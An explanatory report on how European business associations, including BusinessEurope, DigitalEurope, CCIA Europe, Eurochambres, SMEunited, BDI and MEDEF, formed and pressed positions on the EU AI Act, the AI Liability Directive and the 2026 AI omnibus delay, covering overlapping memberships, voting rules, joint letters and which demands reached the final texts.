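# BusinessEurope, its national federations and the digital trade groups on EU AI regulation

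## Who are these business groups, and how do they reach a common position?

BusinessEurope is a Brussels-based confederation of national employers' and industry federations. It lobbies EU institutions on most subjects that affect companies, including, since 2021, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Four other associations lobbied on the same law. DigitalEurope and CCIA Europe speak mainly for technology companies, Eurochambres for chambers of commerce, and SMEunited for craft businesses and small firms.

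The five groups have different members, but some firms and federations belong to two of them. The number of signatories on a joint letter is therefore a poor guide to how many separate interests it represents.

### The five organisations

BusinessEurope began in March 1958 as UNICE, a body to follow the political consequences of the Treaty of Rome. According to BDI, the main federation of German industry, eight federations from six countries founded it. They included BDI itself, Italy's Confindustria and France's CNPF, the forerunner of MEDEF. According to its *What we do*, BusinessEurope now has 42 member federations from 36 countries, some outside the EU, and a Brussels staff of nearly 50. A country can have more than one member, as Germany does with BDI for industry and BDA for employers. BusinessEurope is also a recognised "social partner", which means it can negotiate agreements on employment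 matters with the European trade unions.

DigitalEurope's members are 137 companies and 45 national trade associations from 36 countries, according to its *Digital Simplification Simplify for a stronger Europe*. The companies include some of the world's largest in IT, telecoms and consumer electronics. A large technology firm can therefore take part directly rather than through a national federation. CCIA Europe, the European arm of the Washington-based Computer & Communications Industry Association, has no national federations. Its members are technology firms, many of them American.

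Eurochambres is the association of European chambers of commerce and industry. Aranea, Demougin and colleagues (2021), in *Handbook of European Employers’ Organisations*, list 45 members, 32 staff, five registered lobbyists and a lobbying budget of €1,465,000. Under its 2003 statutes, BusinessEurope admits only federations that companies join voluntarily, whereas in Germany and Austria, for example, the law requires most businesses to belong to a chamber. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Employers Group Partner Organisations* gives SMEunited's full name as the European Association of Craft, Small and Medium-sized Enterprises. The other four groups also include small firms, but only SMEunited exists specifically to represent them.

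### Overlapping membership

Ireland shows how the memberships overlap. Ibec, the Irish business and employers' confederation, belongs to BusinessEurope. It signed the 2003 statutes and is listed in a January 2021 copy of BusinessEurope's *Members*. Technology Ireland is Ibec's group for the technology sector. According to Irish Tech News' *European tech leaders gather in Dublin to chart course for Irish Presidency*, it hosted DigitalEurope's summit of national trade associations on 6 and 7 May 2026. A software company in Dublin can therefore reach the European Commission through Ibec and BusinessEurope, or through Technology Ireland and DigitalEurope. If it is big enough, it can also join DigitalEurope or CCIA Europe directly.

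On 12 May, Ibec and DigitalEurope each published a press release about the summit, calling for simpler digital rules. The openings are identical except for the number of national associations in DigitalEurope, which is 42 in Ibec's *Dublin Summit Sets the Stage for Irish EU Presidency* (2026) and 45 in DIGITALEUROPE's *Dublin Summit Sets the Stage for Irish EU Presidency* (2026). The shared wording is a small sign of how closely their staffs work. Ten days later, the presidents of BusinessEurope's member federations also met in Dublin. Agence Europe's *Maciej Witucki succeeds Fredrik Persson as President of BusinessEurope* (2026) reported that they elected a new president from the Polish federation Lewiatan. Both DigitalEurope and BusinessEurope had reason to meet in Dublin because Ireland was about to take over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet.

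In France, these groups are connected by people as well as memberships. Numeum, the French digital sector's trade association, kept its predecessors' membership of DigitalEurope when it formed in 2021, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *France has turned into a breeding ground for unicorns* (2021). MEDEF's *Les commissions et comités* (2025) lists a company head representing Numeum and its parent federation Syntec as co-chair of MEDEF's commission on digital affairs and innovation, alongside a co-chair from the carmaker Stellantis. The commission has a working group on data and AI, and a committee on digital regulation headed by a lawyer from the defence and electronics group Thales. Maxence Demerlé, MEDEF's digital director, is one of the two MEDEF officials who serve the commission, and also chairs the BusinessEurope working group that deals with AI.

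Because of this overlap, similar wording in two texts may come either from a bargain between separate organisations or from the same experts taking part in both groups' discussions. The overlap does not prove that BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope take the same line. A carmaker that buys AI components and a software company that sells them may want different things from the same law, and MEDEF has to accommodate both before it takes a position to Brussels.

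### How BusinessEurope forms a position

BusinessEurope has seven policy committees and about 60 working groups. The Digital Economy Working Group, under the Internal Market Committee, handles AI as well as the data economy, privacy law, cybersecurity and online platforms.

BusinessEurope's *Policy committees and working groups* describes how the organisation normally reaches a position. The member federations nominate experts to a working group. The experts debate a proposed EU law and reach a consensus on how it would affect companies. BusinessEurope publishes that view as a position paper, one of about 100 a year, and its permanent staff then try to get it into the legislation.

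Each federation must run its own consultations before its experts can speak for it. In France, MEDEF has commissions for this, though their existence does not show what they discussed on any given AI paper. The working group also meets officials. BusinessEurope's *The Digital Rulebook at a turning point* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, joined one of the group's discussions of the EU's digital rules in February 2026. BusinessEurope's *Digital Economy* describes regular meetings of this sort, in which members tell each other and the EU institutions how the rules work in practice.

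The public record is less clear about who approves a paper after the experts reach consensus and before it is published. BusinessEurope explicitly tasks its Social Affairs Committee with adopting the positions its working groups prepare. Its description of the Internal Market Committee mentions only setting priorities and coordinating the groups. That committee may well adopt the AI papers in the same way, but this is an inference.

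The rules for settling disagreements are clearer, at least as they stood in 2003, when BusinessEurope was called UNICE. UNICE attached its statutes to its *Note on the criteria for new consultative members established by the BFUG* when it sought consultative status in the Bologna Process, the intergovernmental reform of higher education. Under Article 7, members seek consensus first and may vote only if "all reasonable attempts to reach common agreement fail". A proposal passes with at least 71% of the weighted votes of the members whose countries it affects. Federations from EU countries have weights based on those of their governments in the Council, and two federations from one country share that country's votes. The same rules apply in the policy committees.

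The threshold is close to the qualified majority that governments needed in the Council at the time, 62 votes out of 87. Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had ten votes each. Counting only the fifteen EU countries of 2003, the federations of any three of these four could have blocked a position paper, but two would have needed support from smaller countries. Including votes from Norway or Switzerland would change the totals slightly. Individual companies had no vote. They could join an advisory group, which paid a subscription towards the budget but got no rights in return.

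The present threshold may differ from these figures, because UNICE became BusinessEurope in 2007, the EU has since grown and then lost the United Kingdom, and four-fifths of the votes is enough to amend the statutes.

Under Article 7.7 of BusinessEurope's 2003 rules, members who hold a minority view can require the position paper to include it, and BusinessEurope must then mention that view whenever it presents the position. BusinessEurope's November 2023 statement on the AI Act, *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (2023), has one footnote of this kind, a milder one reporting that Confindustria had found no common position among its own members. The footnote does not identify which of those members disagreed, or about what. A paper without footnotes may not have had every federation's support either, because a minority view is included only if its holders ask.

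After BusinessEurope publishes a text, its member federations circulate it. The Czech, Bulgarian and French federations host BusinessEurope texts on their own websites, including an open letter on personal data on the site of MEDEF, the French federation. Hosting a text shows that a federation was willing to circulate it under its own name, but is weaker evidence that the federation pressed its own government on the same points.

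The public can see who chairs the group, what it covers, and the finished paper with any footnotes. The drafts, the federations' comments on them and the record of any vote are not public, so it is usually impossible to tell which federation wanted a particular sentence in an AI paper.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. In the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, there are four levels of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. The law bans nine practices outright, such as social scoring, and leaves most systems alone. The business groups have fought chiefly over the high-risk level, where a provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and show conformity before the system goes on the market. A system can become high-risk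 in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, among them sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, and catches AI that is a safety component of a product under those laws, or is itself such a product, where the product needs a check by an outside body. In the 2024 text, Section A of Annex I covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, to which the high-risk rules apply directly. Section B covers cars, aircraft and trains among others, and there the requirements arrive only through the product law itself. (In the Commission's original proposal the product list was Annex II, and lobbying papers from those years use that number.)

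General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, do not fit this scheme well because they have no single use to which a risk level could be assigned. The final law gives their developers separate duties on documentation, copyright and information for companies that build on the models, with further duties for the most powerful models. For high-risk systems, the Act uses the method of EU product-safety law, the "New Legislative Framework". Legislators write general requirements, and the European standards bodies turn them into detailed technical standards. Once the Commission has published the reference of such a "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In many cases the company can then check its own system without an outside assessor. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence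 Act (AI Act)* (2021) welcomed both the standards and the internal checks. But the standards this method depends on were not ready in time, which led to much of the later argument about delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the absence of standards among the reasons why compliance became a heavier burden than legislators had expected.

An EU law of this kind starts with a proposal from the Commission. The Council and the Parliament each settle on a position, and negotiators from all three institutions then meet in "trilogues" to agree on a final text. The AI Act went through this process between 2021 and 2024, and its revision went through it much faster, in 2025 and 2026.

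- **April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **December 2022:** The member states' ministers agree the Council's general approach.
- **June 2023:** The Parliament adopts its negotiating position. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), a paper on behalf of German industry, sets out what companies there hoped to get from the trilogues that followed.
- **10 November 2023:** The trilogue stalls. As Bareis (2023) describes it, Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls GPAI models.
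- **December 2023:** Negotiators reach a political agreement.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** The first eight bans take effect.
- **August 2025:** The obligations for GPAI models begin to apply.
- **19 November 2025:** The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI (the "AI omnibus"), which would amend the Act and postpone its high-risk rules, and a separate omnibus on data and cybersecurity.
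- **March 2026:** The Council adopts its mandate on the AI omnibus on the 13th, and the two lead committees of the Parliament adopt their report on the 18th.
- **June 2026:** The Parliament and the Council adopt the AI omnibus, less than two months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

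## What did the groups ask for while the AI Act was being written?

Between 2021 and 2024 the business groups mostly objected to the same parts of the draft AI Act. They thought the definition of AI was too broad and the high-risk category too large, and they wanted few duties on general-purpose models. They differed more over which companies in the supply chain should carry the remaining duties, and an alliance of small technology firms wanted nearly the opposite of what the large firms' associations did.

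### BusinessEurope's first demands

BusinessEurope published its position paper on 27 October 2021, six months after the Commission's proposal. The proposal defined AI by a list of techniques, including statistical methods that much ordinary software uses. BusinessEurope called this too broad and preferred the definition from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory panel. That definition covered systems that behave intelligently and act with some autonomy.

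BusinessEurope wanted the Act to apply to high-risk systems only where existing law had a clear gap. This mattered most to manufacturers, whose products EU safety law already covers. BusinessEurope accepted that some of the sensitive uses in Annex III needed special rules, but asked for objective criteria to separate the risky applications from the rest. It also wanted each duty to fall on the company able to carry it out. This left open whether that meant the firm selling an AI component or the firm buying it, so both can support the position.

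The proposal let governments set up "sandboxes", schemes in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. BusinessEurope wanted the Act to require governments to set them up, with clear criteria for admitting companies.

Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in standard-setting, had similar complaints. In its *SBS reply to the Artificial Intelligence Act consultation*, it welcomed harmonised rules in general but thought the proposal would overburden small firms. It objected that Annex III included common practices such as credit scoring, and it found the list of AI techniques too vague.

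By late 2022 the Council had moved towards industry on both points. Its draft definition referred to autonomy, and an Annex III system would escape the high-risk rules if its output was purely accessory to a decision. On 30 November, six days before ministers were due to approve the text, BusinessEurope (2022) praised both changes but still worried that the high-risk category overlapped with product-safety law. It also worried that companies would have to wait to learn whether the rules covered them, because the Council had left part of the classification to a later implementing act.

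The third worry was general-purpose AI, which the Commission's proposal had not covered but the Council had added. BusinessEurope argued that including it "defies the logic" of regulating by risk. It feared that Europe would lose access to some systems, and asked for a full impact assessment first. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same day, and within a year general-purpose models were the hardest question in the negotiations.

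### The joint letter of February 2023

The Parliament was then still working on its own version. On 23 February 2023 fourteen associations sent it a joint letter, which BusinessEurope published as BusinessEurope's *Joint industry statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2023). The full text in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* ends with the signatories:

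- **General business:** BusinessEurope.
- **Software and IT:** BSA (The Software Alliance) and ITI (the Information Technology Industry Council).
- **National digital associations:** AFNUM (France), INFOBALT (Lithuania), LIKTA (Latvia) and SEPE (Greece).
- **Manufacturing:** ACEA (cars), CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden machinery), Euralarm (fire and security equipment) and MedTech Europe (medical technology).
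- **Retail and insurance:** EuroCommerce and Insurance Europe.

They asked the Parliament to take more time and to follow seven principles:

1. Keep the risk-based approach of the original proposal, with a definition of "high-risk" to match.
2. Divide responsibilities properly along the value chain, and leave companies free to settle them by contract.
3. Put only truly high-risk uses in Annex III.
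4. Use a definition of AI that industry recognises, in line with the work of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and leave out tools that are not AI.
5. Make clear how the Act applies outside the EU and affects the EU's international partners.
6. Avoid overlaps and conflicts with existing laws.
7. Avoid further uncertainty for investment, trade and innovation.

The last of these is hardly a demand, and most of the others are general enough that a carmaker and a software company could both sign them. General-purpose AI, which BusinessEurope had attacked three months earlier, does not appear. The drafting history is not public, so it is unclear whether the signatories disagreed about it or chose to leave it out.

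DigitalEurope, CCIA Europe, Eurochambres, SMEunited, BDI and MEDEF did not sign. For BDI and MEDEF, this is weak evidence of disagreement, because BusinessEurope had signed and no general national federation did. It is also weak evidence for DigitalEurope, because its own recommendations later in the year repeated several of the seven principles.

Industry was less united on the basic design of the law. *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023) backed the decision to build the Act on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's product-safety method. BusinessEurope had welcomed parts of that method in 2021, but by November 2023 it was complaining that "bolting" AI onto the framework had caused several problems.

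### What BDI wanted from the trilogues

BDI's paper of 19 September 2023 is far more specific than anything BusinessEurope published on the Act in these years. BDI assumed that only ideas already in the Commission's, Council's or Parliament's text could end up in the final Act. For each of the main articles, it therefore chose one of the three versions or rejected them all.

BDI and BusinessEurope wanted much the same things on the definition of AI and the size of the high-risk category. For products, BDI also wanted AI to count as high-risk only if it directly influences the safety features that make an outside check necessary. It opposed a Parliament plan that would have made companies notify a regulator and wait for confirmation if they thought their Annex III system was harmless.

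In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation*, BDI preferred the Parliament's text to the Council's on risk management, on the duties of companies that deploy AI and on harmonised enforcement. It supported a supranational supervisory authority because it feared national regulators would apply the law differently. But it rejected the Parliament's requirement that deployers assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, and its requirement to record energy use.

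BDI's position on foundation models was more accommodating than BusinessEurope's had been in 2022. BDI still thought that regulating tools without a specific purpose contradicted the risk-based approach, but it accepted that the final law needed some way to deal with them. It argued that most duties should fall on whoever decides what a system is for, since a model's developer often cannot know all its uses. The developer should still pass on limited information so that the next company could meet its own obligations. BDI also wanted to delete a duty to publish summaries of copyrighted training data, and it called 36 months "the absolute minimum" for companies and authorities to prepare.

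A month later DIGITALEUROPE (2023) also compared the Parliament's and the Council's texts and asked for a focused definition in line with international work. In between, on 29 September, about fifteen associations jointly asked the EU not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems or on the "building blocks" of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023). They included BSA and CCIA, which called the negotiations "a make-or-break moment" (CCIA Europe, 2023).

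Industry wanted exemptions from the high-risk category, and 118 organisations opposed them in AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). They argued that "Big Tech and other industry players" had lobbied for a loophole that undermined the entire law.

The positions of MEDEF, Eurochambres and SMEunited on the Act itself are harder to establish. MEDEF's *Intelligence artificielle : 10 propositions pour réussir* (2025) came out after the Act had become law and deals largely with topics such as adoption by companies and training 300,000 people a year. MEDEF's earlier views are visible mainly through BusinessEurope, where they cannot be separated from those of the other members. Eurochambres took a detailed position on AI liability. Among the national chambers, Germany's DIHK drew on comments from its local chambers for its paper on the trilogues, *Zu den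 Trilogverhandlungen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz (AI-Act)* (2023). If SMEunited published a paper on the Act in these years, it is not easy to find.

### November 2023: three texts in a week

The negotiators were working on a tiered system, with stricter rules for the most powerful foundation models, when the trilogue stalled on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy then proposed an alternative in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self regulation" through codes of conduct, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Developers would publish "model cards" explaining what each model could and could not do, and would at first face no sanctions for breaking the code. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself.

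Over the next fortnight, business groups published three separate texts on the question.

The first, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), came on 23 November. In it, 33 people, most of them heads of associations, supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They rejected any category of "very capable" or "high-impact" models, arguing that nobody can measure it. Citing Commission data, they also warned that a firm with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single AI product. But according to the Irish government's *AI Act – SME Test*, the Commission's 2021 assessment had concluded that the Act would not affect most small firms, because its obligations covered only high-risk uses.

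On 27 November six technology groups followed: BSA, CCIA, Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco and ITI. Their letter, DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark* (2023), did not endorse the three governments' plan. The groups criticised the proposed tiers because the criteria had no clear link to risk, and asked that any technical threshold rest on scientific consensus. Unlike many industry demands, one of theirs would have added a rule, by creating a formal mechanism for model developers to share information with the companies that deploy their models. The six groups and DigitalEurope all opposed new copyright duties, pointing to the existing EU exception for text and data mining, which allows companies to copy works for analysis unless the rightsholder opts out.

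In a statement dated 29 November, BusinessEurope also wanted developers to pass necessary information down the chain, but it took no side on the governments' plan or on copyright. It mainly objected to the procedure. It argued that proposals had "emerged abruptly" and that the negotiators should agree on what they were regulating before agreeing on the rules. It also disliked the new term "systemic risk", because the draft already used "risk" and "serious risk" in several senses.

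The three letters had similar aims but different signatories. The negotiators hoped to finish within weeks, which is enough to explain the timing of the letters. There is no record of whether the groups also compared drafts.

Not all of BusinessEurope's members backed its statement. The footnote on the lack of a common position at Confindustria, Italy's main industry federation, is attached to the sentence on regulating general-purpose and foundation models, but it refers to all "the issues addressed in this paper", including product liability. Italy's government had joined France and Germany in a common position that month, but nothing published connects this to Confindustria's lack of one. The absence of a German or French footnote does not show that BDI and MEDEF agreed with their governments, since a member has to ask for a footnote.

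Small technology firms had a reason to oppose self-regulation because, if the developer of a model has few binding duties, the company that builds a product on it must do more of the compliance work, perhaps without the information it needs. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which claims to represent more than 45,000 firms, made this argument, DW reported. In *AI Act: The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* (2023), published after the political agreement in December, the Alliance welcomed the decision to regulate very large models under criteria that excluded small companies. DigitalEurope, which had also argued on behalf of small firms, had asked for the opposite.

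### The AI Liability Directive

While the Act was being written, the groups also lobbied on who should pay when AI causes harm. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives. One revised the Product Liability Directive, under which a producer pays for damage from a defective product even without being at fault. The other, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the claimant showed certain facts, including that the defendant had broken a relevant duty, the court would presume that this fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, though the defendant could try to disprove the link.

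Eurochambres was fairly sympathetic at first. In *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (March 2023), it welcomed a degree of harmonisation and the new help for business claimants, since businesses can also suffer damage from AI and the Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons. It objected mainly to the disclosure rules, which would let someone merely considering a lawsuit request evidence, even from third parties. Most national legal systems had no such stage before trial.

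Six weeks later BusinessEurope took a harder line in *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023), though it did not ask the Commission to withdraw the proposal. It doubted the need for either directive and noted that the Commission could cite no court cases of the kind the AI Liability Directive was meant to solve. It compared the combined burden-of-proof rules to "guilty until proven innocent" and warned of "fishing expeditions" for trade secrets. Yet it preferred a fault-based system for AI to strict product liability, and wanted lawmakers to finish the AI Act first. The paper includes a reservation from the Dutch federation VNO, which could not comment on whether to keep a €500 threshold for product claims.

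BusinessEurope did not get what it wanted on product liability. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI, entered into force on 8 December 2024. Opponents of the AI Liability Directive could then also argue that a second set of rules was unnecessary.

On 17 January 2025 eight groups, led by BSA (2025), criticised the proposed AI Liability Directive and the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models. They said the directive would add a layer of regulation "that may not be necessary" (quoted in Stieffatre, *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*). Twelve days later an overlapping set of twelve groups called for the directive's withdrawal in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). The signatories included CCIA Europe, BSA, ITI and the Czech industry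 confederation SPCR, a member of BusinessEurope. Neither BusinessEurope nor DigitalEurope signed.

The Commission announced the withdrawal on 11 February, thirteen days after that letter, in its work programme, which Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2025) reported. CCIA Europe welcomed the news, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The letter may have helped, but the proposal had been in trouble for years. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a general lack of interest among governments and doubts about overlap with product liability, and Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also says the proposal had always been on shaky ground. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

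### The demands and the final text

The AI Act of 2024 matches several of the groups' demands, but this does not prove that lobbying was the cause, because the Council or the Parliament often wanted the same thing.

The definition of AI moved closest to what business had asked for. The Act drops the list of techniques and describes a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. This is close to the OECD's wording. BDI wanted the definition itself to exclude conventional software, but lawmakers left that exclusion in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own.

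The high-risk category also shrank. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The company decides whether its system is exempt and must document and register that decision, but it does not have to wait for a regulator, as BDI had feared it would. The 118 organisations had tried to stop this exemption. It did not bring the certainty BusinessEurope had wanted in 2022. After the Act was in force, the Commission's AI Office was still asking companies about the classification rules in its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*.

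The signatories of the February 2023 letter got different results on product law. ACEA's carmakers came under Section B of Annex I, the indirect route, while MedTech Europe's members came under Section A, so the overlap with existing law remained for medical devices.

Industry lost most clearly on general-purpose models. The Act has the separate tier for powerful models that DigitalEurope had rejected, and it uses the term "systemic risk", which BusinessEurope had objected to. It presumes that a model belongs in that tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Industry did get a requirement that developers give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, which BDI, BusinessEurope and the technology groups had all supported in some form. The Act also kept codes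 of practice, but as a way to comply with binding duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the resulting code as a voluntary tool covering safety, transparency and copyright.

BDI failed to remove the fundamental-rights assessment, but lawmakers limited it mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. BusinessEurope got the compulsory sandboxes it had asked for, and every member state had to have at least one running by August 2026.

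In its first reaction to the agreed text, in February 2024, CCIA Europe said that many of the rules "remain unclear" (Mangin, *AI Act, several sectoral organisations stress importance of ensuring proper implementation*). Companies also had less time to work them out than BDI had wanted. The Act gave them 36 months for AI in products under Annex I, but only 24 for the high-risk uses in Annex III.

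## What did the groups ask for when the AI Act was delayed and revised?

By the summer of 2025, the AI Act's bans already applied and most of its high-risk rules were a year away, but the standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready. All five groups came to support a delay. They disagreed about how long it should be, whether lawmakers should adopt it separately, and how much else in the Act to change.

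### The first demands, July to November 2025

In *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook*, a list of 29 problems with EU digital law published on 17 July 2025, BusinessEurope asked the EU to extend the deadlines for both Annex I and Annex III "by at least 24 months". It argued that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were due only in February 2026, six months before the rules were due to apply. Energy companies would have even less time, because governments had until July 2026 to identify critical entities, which left one month to work out which AI systems in critical infrastructure were high-risk.

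BusinessEurope also wanted a "grace period" for the code of practice on general-purpose models. The obligations the code covers began to apply about two weeks later, on schedule.

BusinessEurope also asked for a different interpretation of the high-risk rules for radio equipment. A manufacturer that follows harmonised standards can sometimes avoid the outside check that makes AI in a product high-risk. BusinessEurope argued that the product should then be exempt from the high-risk rules too, and objected to the Commission's view that it should not. This was a much smaller change than the rewriting of Annex I that other groups wanted in 2026.

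The large national federations were vaguer in their joint texts. The key messages of BDI and MEDEF's *Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU* (2025) call for a "lean, innovation-open and business-friendly" legal framework and for uniform implementation of the Act, but not for a delay. Most of the declaration is about computing capacity, cloud services and skills. The two federations presented the declaration in September at an event hosted by two members of the European Parliament. MEDEF's *L'intelligence artificielle moteur de la transformation industrielle de l'Europe* (2025) does not list regulation among the main points of the discussion.

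BDI and MEDEF also issue a yearly declaration with Confindustria. The *6th Trilateral Business Forum Joint declaration*, from late 2024, mentioned AI only as a field for investment. A year later, two weeks before the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the *7th Trilateral Business Forum Joint declaration* (2025) asked for "coherent, practical legal frameworks" for AI. In the same text, the three federations were more specific about the EU's corporate due-diligence directive, calling for the deletion of one particular article. They may have left detailed demands on the AI Act to BusinessEurope, with which they promised to cooperate, or they may have had none in common.

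### How long a delay, and on what condition?

Niestadt explains that under the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Companies would then have six months for Annex III uses and twelve for products under Annex I. If the confirmation never came, the rules would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

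BusinessEurope's reaction, *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), praised the "flexibility" and said the measures "must be strengthened", but didn't name a date. SMEunited welcomed the link to standards and guidance. Its president, Petri Salminen, said the Commission had understood that small firms need clear rules and tools before they start on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). In March 2026 SMEunited still considered the link necessary.

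Most of the other groups wanted fixed dates, because under the proposal the Commission could bring the rules forward at six months' notice. CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026) accepted the two final dates and asked lawmakers to delete the mechanism for applying the rules earlier. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper of 16 February, in effect did the same.

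BDI (2026) thought even those dates were too early. It argued that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, and that a single standard typically takes at least twelve months to put into practice. It asked for a 24-month delay for all high-risk rules and for fines.

Twelve national confederations took a position between the two in B9+'s *recommendations for further improvements to the AI Omnibus and the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The B9+ includes Ibec, Poland's Lewiatan and the Dutch VNO-NCW, all members of BusinessEurope. The group proposed a single date, partly because the bodies that carry out external checks need about a year to be authorised themselves.

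| | Annex III uses | Products under Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act as adopted in 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| BusinessEurope and BDI | August 2028 (BusinessEurope: or later) | August 2029 (BusinessEurope: or later) |
| B9+ | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| SMEunited | once standards and guidance exist | once standards and guidance exist |
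| AI omnibus as adopted in 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The adopted dates are the ones CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope had accepted. Companies gained 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 for products, while BusinessEurope and BDI had sought 24. SMEunited got a delay but not the condition that standards be ready first, so the rules will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

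In practice the delay can last longer for products already on sale. DigitalEurope and BDI both wanted a firm rule that these products could stay on sale. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), published by the law firm CMS and promoted by Microsoft, explains that under the final law, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change.

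### Two joint letters

On 12 March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE and dozens of other associations wrote to the Parliament and the Council. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), they asked for a "targeted, standalone proposal" that would postpone the deadlines quickly and leave the rest of the omnibus for later. They cited the delay to the EU's sustainability reporting rules, which the Parliament approved separately in April 2025, less than two months after the Commission proposed it.

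*45 Industry Associations Sign a Joint Statement to boost Europe's AI Competitiveness* (2026), which appeared three days later, puts the number of signatories at 45, including DigitalEurope. DigitalEurope's copy of the statement lists 48, probably because some associations signed late.

Eurochambres signed, and so did three members of BusinessEurope: BDI, Finland's EK and the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise. BusinessEurope itself did not sign, nor did MEDEF, Confindustria, SMEunited or CCIA Europe. But Numeum, which co-chairs MEDEF's digital commission, signed along with three other French associations, and Anitec-Assinform signed for Italy's technology sector.

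BDI's signature is no surprise, because its February paper contains many of the same demands as the one DigitalEurope had published a week earlier. Both have a section headed "Align legal bases with the GDPR", and in both the main demand on products begins "For these reasons, Annex I should be streamlined by". Either BDI worked from DigitalEurope's text or both used an earlier one.

The second letter, dated 10 April, was BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which called for a swift agreement on the whole text. CCIA Europe, BSA, ITI, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and eleven others signed it. Only the carmakers' association ACEA signed both letters.

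The letters differ mostly because of their dates. On 12 March neither the Council nor the Parliament had a position, and a separate delay was insurance. The Council agreed its position the next day and the Parliament's committees agreed theirs on 18 March, and both positions included fixed dates. By 10 April the full Parliament had adopted its position, which included the change to Annex I that the March signatories wanted. A new proposal would have risked what they had already gained. CCIA Europe had not opposed a separate delay in principle either, and in January had asked for one if the talks stalled.

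The groups' aims also differed somewhat. DigitalEurope wanted to handle the delay separately so that lawmakers would have time for a deeper revision of the Act. It feared that the August deadline would push them into choosing "urgency over quality". CCIA Europe wanted lawmakers to "focus strictly on targeted improvements". The March letter is mainly about industrial products, while the April signatories devoted much of their text to labelling AI-generated content, which the March letter does not mention.

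### Moving products from Section A to Section B

DigitalEurope, BDI and the March signatories wanted to move products that already had their own safety laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so that manufacturers would need one set of documents and one assessment.

The Commission had set a precedent in December 2025, when it proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate health package. DigitalEurope argued that the same reasoning applied to machinery, radio equipment and the rest of Section A. Both DigitalEurope and BDI added the condition that sectoral rules must never require more than the AI Act does. CCIA Europe had not asked for the move in January, but by April it "fully" supported the Parliament's version.

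Niestadt reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that changes to sectoral laws, such as the one on medical devices, might leave the AI Act's safeguards without effect. The April signatories answered this kind of concern by saying that the move would preserve high safety standards. Whether it does depends on what each product law eventually requires.

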